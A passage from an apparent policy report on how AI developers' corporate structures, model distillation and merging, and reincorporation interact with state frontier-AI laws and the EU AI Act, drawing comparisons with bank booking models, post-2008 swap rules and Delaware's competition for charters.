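Selling the weights leaves a wider gap. A buyer that only runs the model is not a frontier developer in any of the three states, however large its revenue, because it did not train the model. The seller must produce a transparency report, because a sale to a third party is a deployment. But the duties to report incidents and follow a framework cover the developer's own frontier models, and after the sale the seller can argue that the model is no longer its own. New York and Illinois require a new disclosure statement when a model changes owners, so they may learn of the sale without gaining authority over how the buyer secures the weights. A licence is safer from a regulator's point of view because the developer still owns the model.

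Illinois defines a frontier developer as someone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, while California and New York use "has trained". A company that stopped training models but kept earning money from its existing ones could argue that it was no longer a frontier developer under Illinois law.

A new company spun out with the model and its staff might gain time. Suppose ParentCo's many small shareholders receive the shares of NewCo on 1 March 2027, and nobody controls both companies. NewCo earns $3 billion in the rest of that year and trains a new frontier model. Because it did not exist in 2026, it had no revenue in the preceding calendar year and would not be a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028. Illinois would not require its first audit until 90 days after that. A court might treat NewCo as a continuation of the old company and attribute that company's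 history to it, but the statutes do not provide for this. If one founder controlled both companies, they would be affiliates and there would be no delay.

### How the leading developers are organised

The large developers already use several companies, though their published documents do not show a division as sharp as the one in the invented example. In 2025, OpenAI's European terms of use named OpenAI Ireland Limited as the contracting company in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and its American terms named OpenAI OpCo, LLC. Anthropic's commercial terms named Anthropic Ireland, Limited for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and Anthropic, PBC elsewhere. These Irish companies are roughly in DeployCo's position. Signing contracts through them does not change who trained the models, so it does not move the duties under the state laws. OpenAI's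 Irish company was serving European customers in 2024, before any of the three states had a frontier law.

The Commission's 2025 list of signatories to the code of practice for general-purpose models included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. The list uses the companies' familiar names, so it does not show which subsidiary is the provider.

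OpenAI's ownership shows why control is hard to measure. After its October 2025 restructuring, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the operating company and Microsoft about 27%. Despite its smaller stake, the Foundation has control in any ordinary sense because it appoints the operating company's directors. Whether Microsoft is an affiliate makes no practical difference under the state laws, because OpenAI's own revenue is far above $500 million. It would matter for a young laboratory with little revenue and a very large minority investor.

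### Dividing the work by model

A developer can also change which models the law covers without restructuring its companies. Besides fine-tuning, it can use distillation or merging. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, usually on the larger model's outputs. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, and takes very little new computation.

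In all three states, the compute count includes any material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". So a developer cannot keep a model below the threshold by dividing its own training into stages. But a distilled model has new weights, and training it probably does not count as modifying the larger model. Suppose TrainCo trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, keeps it in-house, and sells a smaller model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to distil from it. On the natural reading, the smaller model is not a frontier model and needs no transparency report. TrainCo would still need a framework and risk summaries for the large model, but customers would use only the model without a report. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, New York's December 2025 text covered smaller models trained to similar capabilities if computation cost more than $5 million.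 The amended law dropped that rule.

Merging is harder to classify. If a developer averages two models that each took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the result is a frontier model only if both training runs count. The state laws refer to "the original training run", which does not fit a model with two.

For a developer's own models, by contrast, the Commission's guidelines start a model's lifecycle at the large pre-training run and count any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. The guidelines list distillation, compression and merging among the techniques that make it hard to tell one model from the next. TrainCo's distilled model would therefore probably share the large model's duties, even if a subsidiary did the distilling on TrainCo's instructions.

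Under a separate test, an independent company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The guidelines use these fixed amounts only as a fallback, although artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists them as the threshold. A company above the threshold must document its changes and the data it used. If the original model carried systemic risk, the company must also meet the duties for such models.

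The one-third figure also appears in the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake rather than a sign of a revised version, because the 2025 document has the same day and month.

The EU and state tests can give opposite answers, as three invented cases show:

| Original model | Modification by an unrelated company | EU provider? | Frontier developer in the three states? |
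|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁵ operations | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes, above one-third | No, the total is 8.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁷ operations | 3 × 10²⁶ | No, below one-third | Yes, its own computation exceeds 10²⁶ |
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁴ | No | Probably not in California or New York; less clear in Illinois |

In the second case, a company could use three times the American computation threshold to modify someone else's model without becoming a provider in the EU. If three unconnected companies modified a model in turn, each adding 30% of the original computation, the model would end up with 1.9 times the original amount and none of them would become a provider. For companies in one group, the Commission would look at whether the modifier was really acting for the original provider, and it treats control of the weights as an important factor.

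The Commission expects few modifiers to cross the one-third threshold at present and calls the test mainly forward-looking. Ball and Ramakrishnan question its assumption that large changes in a model need a lot of computation. They cite industry estimates from 2025 that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, used 10 to 20% of a model's total computation, and they credit post-training with much of the recent gain in reasoning. An outside company could therefore repeat all of post-training and stay under the threshold.

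Responsibility can also move further downstream. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a company may become an AI system's provider if its changes make the system high-risk. A customer that adapted DeployCo's chatbot to screen job applicants could take on a provider's duties, while the provider of the underlying model kept its own.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

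Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, would avoid many of these questions by applying frontier regulation to the company. Their sample statute covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The company's duties could extend to everything it trains, stores or deploys, without anyone having to decide where one model ends and the next begins.

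Their main complaint about computing thresholds is that they miss capable models. OpenAI released a preview of o1 and the much smaller o1-mini in September 2024, about two weeks before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. The smaller model almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, but it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Computation is also hard to count, because regulators would have to decide whether to include what is used to generate artificial training data or repeat a failed run. If states decided differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in another, and developers would have a reason to keep models just below the threshold.

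Some dangers do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or a capable agent that knows nothing about pathogens might work with a weaker model that knows about them. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure of internal process can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. They contrast both with drug makers, whose products do not usually become riskier after release.

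Their approach would handle some of the invented cases better than the current laws do. It would cover TrainCo's distilled model along with the rest of the company's work. It would also count NewCo's planned spending from the start, so NewCo would not gain ten months. SB 53 partly takes this approach. It uses a computing threshold to identify frontier developers, then regulates parts of their conduct, such as internal governance.

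A company test would still miss a buyer of model weights that spends little on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge the broader form of this problem, that dangerous capabilities might spread to developers well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer. They suggest a separate regime if there are few such developers and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if there are many. They also warn that strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty.

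They are more confident about companies that divide their spending to stay below the threshold. Courts can already hold owners responsible for a company they have abused, and bankruptcy, labour and banking law all have ways of treating related companies as one. They also expect bad-faith schemes to be obvious because there are only five to ten American firms at the frontier. These arguments are persuasive for TrainCo and its sisters, although the sample statute refers only to "an individual or entity" and would need an affiliate clause like California's. They are less persuasive for JVCo, whose owners might have good commercial reasons for sharing the work and no common parent. Banking regulators have worked on this problem for longer, and they supervise a banking group as one firm, which none of the four AI laws provides for.

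## Bank booking models: risk in one place, legal entity in another

A large bank is a group of companies, and for every trade it must choose which of them will sign the contract. The largest American banks have between 2,000 and 3,000 affiliates, hundreds of them in the Cayman Islands, according to *Margin Requirements for Uncleared Swaps for Swap Dealers and Major Swap Participants* (2016) from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most swaps in the United States.

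A bank's booking model determines which legal entity records a trade and carries its risk, whoever made the trade. That entity is liable to the client, must hold capital against possible losses, and answers to the supervisor where it is licensed. The people who found the client and those who manage the risk may work for other companies in other countries.

### One swap in three countries

Suppose an American banking group has a sales office in Paris, a trading floor in London and a licensed subsidiary in Frankfurt. A French manufacturer has borrowed €100 million for five years at a floating interest rate and wants protection against a rise. The Paris office sells it an interest rate swap, a contract in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays a floating rate. The manufacturer pays 3% a year and receives the floating rate, both on €100 million.

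The Frankfurt subsidiary signs the contract, so it loses money in any year when the floating rate is above 3%. At the same moment it makes a mirror-image swap with the London affiliate, paying 2.995% and receiving the floating rate. London then makes another swap with an outside dealer at the market rate of 2.98%. The net payments for one year would be:

| Floating rate | Manufacturer and Frankfurt | Frankfurt and London | London and outside dealer |
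|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Manufacturer pays €1,000,000 | Frankfurt pays €995,000 | London pays €980,000 |
| 5% | Frankfurt pays €2,000,000 | London pays €2,005,000 | Dealer pays €2,020,000 |

At either rate, Frankfurt keeps €5,000 and London keeps €15,000. Bankers call this back-to-back booking. In remote booking, an employee of one company enters the client's trade directly in the books of another, so there is no mirror trade. With a split desk, the Frankfurt subsidiary has its own traders, who manage the risk that arises there, while the main desk in London manages the rest.

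Managing risk centrally has advantages. If a Spanish client wants the opposite swap, traders in London can offset the two and hedge only the difference. A group might therefore choose this booking model even if the rules were the same everywhere.

The arrangement becomes dangerous when part of the group fails. Suppose the London affiliate collapses after a year, with the floating rate at 5%. Frankfurt still owes the manufacturer €2 million a year, or €8 million over the remaining four years if rates stay there, but no longer receives the matching payments from London. Collateral from London might cover some or all of the loss. But Frankfurt has earned €5,000 from the trade and may not employ anyone who could arrange a new hedge.

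### The ECB's substance requirements

This became a practical problem on 1 January 2021, when Britain left the EU's single market. Banks in London lost the right to serve customers across the EU, and several moved business to subsidiaries in the euro area. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, worried that these subsidiaries would be empty shells, with a licence and a balance sheet but all their risk managers elsewhere.

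In its *Supervisory expectations on booking models* (2018), the ECB had already told banks that each subsidiary should have managers in the EU with full control of its balance sheet, and should book trades with EU clients and manage their risk in the EU. The subsidiary should be able to hedge material risks with counterparties outside its own group and to keep operating if it lost access to London. Cost savings could not be the only reason for relying on a risk desk outside the EU.

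The ECB also treated a subsidiary's own branch in London like a separate foreign company. Otherwise, a bank could have moved its London traders into a branch of the Frankfurt subsidiary and counted them as local staff.

Most banks fell well short. The ECB's desk-mapping review, which began in spring 2020, examined 264 trading desks at seven institutions. *The desks mapping review* (Enria, 2022) reported that about 70% of the desks used back-to-back booking and around 20% were split desks. Besides the risk of a parent failing, Enria, who then chaired the ECB's Supervisory Board, was concerned that remote risk managers make it harder for local directors to see what is happening, and that directors have less reason to care when their subsidiary passes its profits abroad.

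The ECB ranked the desks by the risk they generated, their trading income, the value they traded and their number of trades, and concluded that 56 of them, or 21%, needed action. Enria said these 56 accounted for about 46% of the desks' risk-weighted exposure, the measure on which capital requirements are based. The ECB's *Post-Brexit stocktake and the way forward* (2023) put the share at around 40% of a total of €91 billion.

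Banks would have to run 14 of the 56 desks entirely from within the EU and greatly strengthen local management of the others. The ECB expected the number of traders to rise by 132 to 306. It could also require a local head of desk whose pay depended on the subsidiary's results, limits on hedging within the group, and stronger controls over remote booking. Banks would have up to 18 months to comply after receiving their final decisions.

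The demands were modest. Even at €1 million a year each, a high estimate, the additional traders would cost €132 million, compared with the €4 billion in net trading income that the ECB attributed to the 264 desks. That is enough to make an empty shell less attractive without making a European subsidiary pointless. The ECB accepted that some foreign exchange risk was better managed centrally, and banks proposed to keep a mixture of booking models.

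The published expectations had not achieved this by themselves. Most desks were still back-to-back almost two years after the expectations were published, and the ECB needed binding decisions addressed to individual banks. In June 2026 it said expressly that its supervisory expectations do not bind banks, and it discontinued about 40 of the roughly 130 publications it had reviewed, according to PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026).

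The ECB can also discourage back-to-back booking through the legal limit on how much a bank may be owed by any one group. The law has exemptions for a bank's own affiliates, but A&O Shearman's *ECB's revision of its options and discretions* explains that a bank now needs approval before it can use the exemption for affiliates outside the EU. Every mirror swap can add to what London owes Frankfurt, so a subsidiary that hedged everything with London could reach the limit.

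Under Directive (EU) 2024/1619, from 11 January 2027 a bank from outside the EU will generally need a branch in a member state to take deposits, lend or give guarantees to customers there, unless it does so through a subsidiary. The directive makes exceptions for customers who approach the bank on their own initiative, for other banks and for companies in the same group. The branch must keep a register of the business it originates as well as the business it books, so a loan arranged in Paris and booked in New York would still appear in it. The branch requirement would cover a loan to the French manufacturer but not, in general, the swap, because the directive exempts investment services.

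### How American banks removed a guarantee

American regulators had the opposite problem, because business was leaving their territory. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required dealers to trade the most common swaps on electronic platforms open to all buyers and sellers, and to keep better records. Congress applied the swap rules abroad only to activities with a "direct and significant connection" to American commerce, or where needed to prevent evasion. In July 2013 the CFTC issued guidance on what that meant. The guidance applied more of the rules to foreign affiliates whose trades an American parent guaranteed than to unguaranteed affiliates.

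Under a guarantee, the parent in New York promised to pay if, say, its London affiliate could not. According to a Reuters investigation, *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015), virtually all swaps by foreign affiliates had one. The CFTC's jurisdiction over these swaps therefore depended on a contract term that the banks themselves had drafted.

The banks had been looking for ways around the rules for some time. In March 2012 Goldman Sachs asked clients for standing permission to move their swaps between affiliates around the world. Reuters' *Wall Street finds a foreign detour around U.S. derivatives rules* reported that Morgan Stanley and Goldman were telling foreign clients they could avoid the new rules for the time being by trading through the banks' overseas units. Banks also relied on footnote 513 of the CFTC's guidance to arrange trades in the United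 States and book them abroad. Treasury & Risk's *Wall Street Bid on Cross-Border Swaps Quashed* (2013) reported that the CFTC moved to stop this in November 2013.

Banks then removed the guarantees. By mid-2014 the five largest, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley, had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts, by one derivatives lawyer's estimate. American banks were trading as actively as before, but the data now counted their London affiliates' trades as those of European banks. As a result, American banks' monthly trading in euro interest rate swaps between dealers appeared to fall from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014.

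The banks' lobbyists argued that the change reduced risk to the United States because, without a guarantee, an affiliate's creditors rather than its parent would bear the loss if it failed. *Summer Reading* (2015), from the derivatives trade association ISDA, said that foreign clients often preferred a local counterparty to avoid complying with two sets of rules at once. Bank executives also told Levinson that European trading platforms were shutting American banks out to avoid the CFTC's jurisdiction. These are plausible commercial reasons, but they also describe regulatory arbitrage, since the clients and platforms wanted to avoid American rules.

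Swap prices cast some doubt on the claim about risk. Investors told Levinson that the change had little effect on what they paid, although a client who loses a guarantee should want better terms, as one hedge fund's lawyer said. The investors may have expected the parent to rescue its affiliate anyway to protect its own reputation, or they may have had no bargaining power. JPMorgan told one fund to sign the new contract or find another bank.

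### The regulator's reply

The CFTC wrote to the five banks in July 2014 to ask about the practice, according to American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury*. The agency's main response came two years later in a rule on margin, the collateral that each side of a swap must hand over in case it defaults. The rule exempted some trades between foreign companies, but not those of any dealer whose accounts are consolidated with an American parent's (CFTC, 2016). Removing a guarantee therefore does not affect whether a dealer qualifies for the exemption.

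This closed only part of the gap, because it did not address the requirement to trade on open platforms. The CFTC's margin rules also covered only dealers without a banking regulator, about 54 of the 106 then registered, although the banking regulators had similar rules for the rest. In October 2016 the agency proposed wider changes to its cross-border rules, but it withdrew them in January 2020, citing market developments and respect for foreign regulators, according to Better Markets' *Comment Letter on Cross Border Application of the Registration Thresholds*.

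In July 2020 the CFTC adopted a new test for large foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Under it, a "significant risk subsidiary" must register if it does enough swap business, even without a guarantee. But the category excludes subsidiaries that face comparable capital and margin rules abroad, and those whose parent is under consolidated supervision by the Federal Reserve. All five banks in the Reuters investigation fall under the second exclusion. The CFTC also withdrew its 2013 advice on trades arranged in the United States and booked abroad.

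Tarbert (2020), in *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert in Support of Final Cross-Border Swap*, defended the exclusion by arguing that the Federal Reserve already supervises these groups at home and abroad. Consolidated supervision treats a corporate group as one firm. In the example, the mirror swap between Frankfurt and London cancels out in the group's accounts, leaving the manufacturer's swap and the hedge with the outside dealer. A supervisor who sets capital requirements for the whole group can therefore largely ignore which affiliate booked each swap.

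Berkovitz (2020), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on the Final Rule*, objected that American dealers could again avoid the CFTC's rules by booking swaps with foreign clients in offshore affiliates. Tarbert has the better argument on solvency, because the Federal Reserve can require the group to hold capital against its London trades. Berkovitz's objection is stronger for the rest of Dodd-Frank, because trading on open platforms was meant to bring in new dealers and reduce fees in a business worth an estimated $40 billion to $60 billion a year to 16 large banks, and a group-wide capital requirement does neither.

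### How much business moved

Gandré, Mariathasan and colleagues (2021) measured the shift in *Unintended Consequences of the Global Derivatives Market Reform*, combining data on the interest rate swaps held by the five banks' foreign subsidiaries from 2010 to 2019 with an index of how far each of 18 countries and the EU had carried out the same international reforms. Up to 60% of the banks' activity moved abroad, particularly to countries with weaker rules. The largest change was at Citigroup, which held almost all its swaps in the United States in 2010 and had moved more than 60% of them abroad by 2015.

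These figures count the face value of contracts, which is far larger than the money at risk, and 60% is the top of the range. Between 2015 and 2019 the trend reversed slightly as other countries caught up with the American rules. Gandré and colleagues also found that foreign subsidiaries in stricter countries had steadier trading portfolios but took more risk overall, which they interpret as banks taking more risk elsewhere to offset the cost of the rules.

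Gandré and colleagues cite two earlier studies of lending with similar findings. Houston and colleagues (2012) found that bank capital flowed from more restrictive countries to less restrictive ones, and Temesvary (2018) found that American banks lent less in tightly regulated countries and were less likely to have affiliates there.

The best-known estimate of a leakage rate, the share of a rule's effect that reappears outside its reach, comes from a study of British lending, *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014). The study uses an unusual feature of British regulation between 1998 and 2007, when the Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, set a separate minimum capital ratio for each of 104 British banks and British subsidiaries of foreign banks. The ratios ranged from 8% to 23% of risk-weighted assets. Another 173 foreign banks operated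 through branches, which followed their home countries' capital rules, typically a flat 8%.

Aiyar and colleagues estimated that when a regulated bank's required capital ratio rose by one percentage point, its growth in lending to businesses outside finance fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over the following quarters. They then matched each branch with the regulated banks that lent to the same industries, and used changes in those banks' capital requirements to isolate the lending cuts that the rules caused. For each 1% that regulated banks cut, lending by the branches grew by about 3%.

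The branches were much smaller, so 3% of their lending was far less than 1% of the regulated banks' lending. An average branch lent £630 million a quarter and an average regulated bank £9.5 billion. The leakage rate is therefore

3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 33%

Aiyar and colleagues give 32.9%, and the small difference comes from rounding. About a third of the cut in lending reappeared at the branches. They think this is probably a lower bound, because borrowers could also have gone to lenders abroad or sold bonds.

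The estimate measures borrowers switching banks, not banks moving loans within their own group. Some groups had both a regulated subsidiary and a branch in Britain. In a footnote, Aiyar and colleagues report preliminary evidence that these groups moved loans between the two when the subsidiary's requirement changed, and that the effect was larger than between unrelated banks. If that is right, leakage is worst when one owner controls entities on both sides of the regulatory boundary, a case that an affiliate clause can cover.

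### The same rule under different supervisors

A rule can also lose force without any business moving, if some supervisors enforce it more leniently than others. This is hard to test by comparing banks, because a bank that expects trouble may choose a lenient supervisor. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by studying state-chartered American banks, which federal and state examiners inspect alternately, every 12 or 18 months. The law fixes the rotation, so neither the bank nor its condition determines who inspects it next.

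Each examination ends with a rating of the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who upgraded them more often. The gap was widest in the rating of management, which leaves the most room for judgement. Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans and higher capital.

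States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures and recovered less from troubled banks, although this is a correlation across states and weaker evidence than the rotation. Examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when state agencies had less money and fewer skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the theory that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them, but did find that banks' decisions to enter or relocate to a state were related to how lenient its examiners were.

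Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, later cited the 2008 failure of Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in American history, as an example of poor coordination between two supervisors. Both were federal agencies, so the problem can also arise within the federal government, as well as between state and federal regulators.

The findings matter for frontier AI because California, New York and Illinois have similar laws and separate enforcers. California has the most to lose if a developer based there moves away, and new offices in all three states may lack people who can assess a frontier model. But a developer covered by all three laws faces all three enforcers at once, so it never has a period under only the most lenient one. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision was tougher when federal and state examiners both inspected a bank every period than after they began taking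 turns. By analogy, adding a second or third state law could strengthen enforcement even if its text were identical to the first.

### A booking model for AI

The division of an AI developer into DeployCo, which sells access to a model, TrainCo, which trains it, and HostCo, which runs it, resembles the bank's division of labour:

| Bank | AI group | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Paris office finds the client | DeployCo signs customers | DeployCo is also party to the contract |
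| London desk understands and manages the risk | TrainCo can evaluate and retrain the model | State safety laws put their duties here |
| Frankfurt subsidiary holds the position | HostCo holds the weights | HostCo has almost no safety duties |

Banking rules mostly apply to the company that books the trade, so a bank can change its supervisor by booking the trade through a different legal entity. The state AI laws instead apply to the company that trained the model, which usually has the expertise to make it safer.

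The EU's rules leave more room for something like an empty shell. Suppose DeployCo is in Dublin, commissions the model from TrainCo and sells it under its own name, which makes it the provider. It would have to evaluate the model, mitigate its risks and report incidents to the Commission, but only engineers in San Francisco could examine or repair the model. The Commission could fine DeployCo, but DeployCo might not know about a dangerous incident at HostCo until someone chose to tell it.

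A substance requirement for AI could be modelled on the ECB's expectations. The provider might have to employ people able to test the model, have a contractual right to the logs and weights needed for testing, and have authority to suspend the service without asking its parent. None of the four AI laws requires a provider or frontier developer to keep such staff in the jurisdiction. The ECB's crisis test is whether a bank's Frankfurt entity could keep operating without London, but an AI supervisor would mainly need to know whether the local company could shut the model down.

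The guarantee episode shows the risk of relying on connecting factors that a company can rewrite. The Commission's guidelines let TrainCo avoid being the provider in some cases if it clearly excludes use of its model in the EU. If regulators accepted the exclusion on paper while DeployCo went on serving Europeans, the clause would work much like a deleted guarantee. The consolidation test that the CFTC used in 2016 would be harder to avoid, and it could supply the definition of control that the state laws lack. It would cover TrainCo, whose parent owns all its shares, but probably not a joint venture with three equal owners, since none of them would normally consolidate it.

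### Where the comparison fails

Swaps were also unusually easy to move. A bank could transfer one to London by amending a contract, and the rules it avoided threatened a very profitable business. To avoid New York's AI law, a developer would have to move research work and give up customers, and it would save much less. The 60% and 33% figures therefore cannot be used as forecasts for AI, although they show how much can move when moving is easy.

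The British estimate was possible only because the regulator set a different number for each bank and could see every bank's lending in pounds. A capital ratio also lets a supervisor compare two banks or tighten a rule by one point. No equivalent figure exists for the danger a model poses, and two developers can meet the same state requirement with very different frameworks.

Consolidated accounts are also a poor model for supervising AI groups. They work because financial positions can be added together, with debts between affiliates cancelling out to leave the group's position. Safety can't be added up this way. If TrainCo protects the weights well and HostCo protects them badly, a thief will target HostCo, so the group is about as secure as its weaker company. Supervising an AI group as one firm would mean inspecting every affiliate that can access the weights, with no equivalent of a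 consolidated balance sheet to start from.

Bank supervisors also assign staff to follow a single bank continuously. The ECB has a team for each large bank, and it examined desks for more than three years before it was ready to issue final decisions on the 56. The nearest equivalent in the state AI laws is the annual audit in Illinois, and the developer hires the auditor.

The largest difference between transferring a swap and transferring an AI model is that the developer can keep a copy of the model. When a bank transfers a swap from New York to London, the New York company no longer has it, and if the London company fails without a guarantee, its own creditors take much of the loss. A new booking model can therefore move some financial losses away from a parent and its home country. When a developer sends weights to an affiliate abroad and keeps the original, the second copy adds another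 place from which someone could steal or misuse the model. A biological or cyber attack would also harm people who had no contract with any company in the group. Moving the model to another affiliate changes who must answer for that harm, but the same people could still suffer it.

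## Choosing a home state: Delaware, its rivals and AI companies

An American company can change part of the law that governs it by moving its charter to another state, without moving its staff or offices. It needs only one legal entity to do this, whereas a bank needs at least two to change which rules cover a trade. Tesla and Dell have both reincorporated this way since 2024. The AI safety laws apply regardless of where a developer has its charter. But OpenAI and Anthropic have written some of their safety commitments into Delaware charters, and those commitments depend partly on Delaware law.

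### The internal affairs doctrine

Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes among a company's directors, officers and shareholders, wherever the company operates. New York's highest court reaffirmed the rule in May 2025 in *Ezrasons, Inc. v. Rudd*. An investor had sued dozens of current and former directors and officers of Barclays, an English bank, on the bank's behalf. English law allows only shareholders listed on the company's register to bring such suits, and the investor was not listed. It argued that a New York statute let it sue anyway. The court held that English law applied and that only a clearly worded statute could displace the doctrine.

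The court reasoned that directors would face conflicting demands if every state could regulate the same board. It also reasoned that shareholders choose a jurisdiction's law when they invest, and that the rule upholds that choice.

The doctrine does not cover a company's dealings with outsiders. Suppose a developer with its headquarters in San Francisco converts from a Delaware to a Nevada corporation on 1 March. From that day, Nevada law determines when shareholders can sue the directors and which records they can inspect. If the developer discovers a critical safety incident on 2 March, it still has 15 days to report the incident to California. The move does not change its revenue, computing power or New York customers, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply as they did in February. In the inequality for restructuring, both the compliance cost saved (C) and the value of earlier release (V) are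 zero.

States sometimes try to regulate the boards of companies that are headquartered there but incorporated elsewhere. Oxford Law Blogs' *New Challenges to the Internal Affairs Doctrine* (2023) gives the example of SB 826, which required public companies headquartered in California to have a minimum number of women directors. A Los Angeles court struck the law down in 2022 on equal-protection grounds, leaving open whether a state can regulate the internal affairs of a company incorporated elsewhere. A safety law that dictated who sat on a developer's board would raise that question again. SB 53 mostly avoids it, because it requires large developers to describe and follow their internal safety procedures but doesn't change the balance of power between directors and shareholders.

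### The race to the bottom and the race to the top

Delaware charges companies incorporated there a yearly franchise tax. William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that this income gave the state a reason to please managers, who usually propose where to incorporate. Other states would have to relax their own laws or lose companies, in what he called a race for the bottom. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

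Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that if a state's law let managers enrich themselves, investors would pay less for shares in its companies. Those companies would then pay more for capital, and buyers could take them over cheaply and replace the managers. He argued that competition between states should therefore produce the law that shareholders want.

Roberta Romano tested this in 1985 on about 150 companies that had changed their state of incorporation. Their share prices rose by about 4% more than the market over the three days around the announcement of the move. Many of the companies announced acquisitions or other plans at about the same time, which weakens the price rises as evidence. Romano also argued that Delaware's dependence on the franchise tax reassured companies, because the state would risk losing that revenue if it made its law worse.

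In 2001, Robert Daines compared companies' values using Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. In a sample of more than 4,000 listed companies from 1981 to 1996, those incorporated in Delaware were worth up to 5% more than similar companies elsewhere and were more likely to receive takeover bids. Guhan Subramanian extended the period to 2002 and found that only small companies had the premium, and that it disappeared after 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98% of his sample by size, had no premium in any year from 1991. So any advantage from Delaware's law was either temporary or too small to detect among larger companies.

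Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found that 58% of about 6,500 public companies had Delaware charters at the end of 1999, and that most of the rest were incorporated where they were headquartered. States with none of the standard laws against hostile takeovers kept on average 23% of the companies headquartered there, while states with all of them kept 49%. This supports Cary's view, because takeover protection mainly benefits managers. Marcel Kahan later disputed the finding, because in his data flexible statutes and good courts attracted companies and takeover protection did not.

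Michal Barzuza has argued that states competing for companies do not all change their laws in the same direction, because each state attracts a different kind of company. When Nevada sharply reduced directors' and officers' liability in 2001, Delaware did not need to match it. In 2014, Barzuza and David Smith found that Nevada companies were 30% to 40% more likely than others to publish accounts that they later had to correct. They attributed this largely to companies that wanted weak oversight choosing Nevada. Ofer Eldar has since found that Nevada law raised the value of some small companies, perhaps because they could least afford lawsuits.

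Even if Winter was right about shareholders, his argument gives little reassurance about AI safety. Share prices discipline managers for shareholders' losses. In a catastrophe, most of the losses would fall on other people, and limited liability caps what shareholders can lose. Investors could therefore favour a state whose law made directors less careful about risks to the public.

### Departures from Delaware since 2024

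In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's $56 billion Tesla pay package in *Tornetta v. Musk*. Tesla reincorporated in Texas that June. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025, but by then other companies had followed Tesla.

Delaware responded in March 2025 with SB 21. The law gave boards clearer ways to approve deals with a controlling shareholder without facing a court's strictest review, and it narrowed shareholders' rights to inspect internal records. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law on 27 February 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *DExit One Year Later*.

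Texas went further in 2025 with SB 29, which wrote into statute the courts' traditional deference to directors' business decisions. It also lets companies set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% for listed companies, for anyone suing on the company's behalf. At SpaceX, which has a Texas charter and went public at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, 3% would be about $53 billion. In Delaware, one share can be enough. Foley & Lardner, whose partners helped to draft the Texas law, considers Texas a genuine rival to Delaware but concedes that Delaware is decades ahead in case law.

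Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts 33 companies worth at least $250 million that left Delaware between January 2024 and 1 July 2026, mostly for Nevada or Texas, and five that moved in. At the end of June, 3,579 listed companies of that size had headquarters in the United States. Daily Journal's *The race for corporate America* puts Delaware's share of American companies generally at two-thirds. If Delaware had the same share of these larger companies, about 1.4% of its large companies have left. The loss is more serious by value, since the nine largest departures were worth about $1.2 trillion when they moved, half of it from Tesla.

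New listings show a similar contrast. By Analysis Group's count, Delaware's share of large initial public offerings fell to 77% in 2025 and recovered to 87% in the first half of 2026. By market value, however, its share in that half-year was only 7%, almost entirely because of SpaceX. *DExit* (2026), on TheCorporateCounsel.net, reports figures from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey that put Delaware's 2025 share at just under 62% and Nevada's at nearly 17%. Much of the difference between the two 2025 figures for Delaware probably comes from small companies, which Analysis Group leaves out.

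Founders and other large shareholders drive many of the moves. Of the twelve large companies that left in the first half of 2026, six had a single shareholder with more than a third of the votes. Michael Dell held 78% of the votes at Dell, where the move passed with 94%. Without such a shareholder, the result is less certain. Datadog's proposal won 57%, and Archer Aviation's proposal to move to Texas failed in June with 31%. LexBlog's *July Reincorporation Update* (2026) notes that Archer's shareholders had earlier rejected a proposal to protect its officers from some damages claims. Texas and Nevada companies have this protection by default, so the move would have provided it.

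### What Delaware law does for safety

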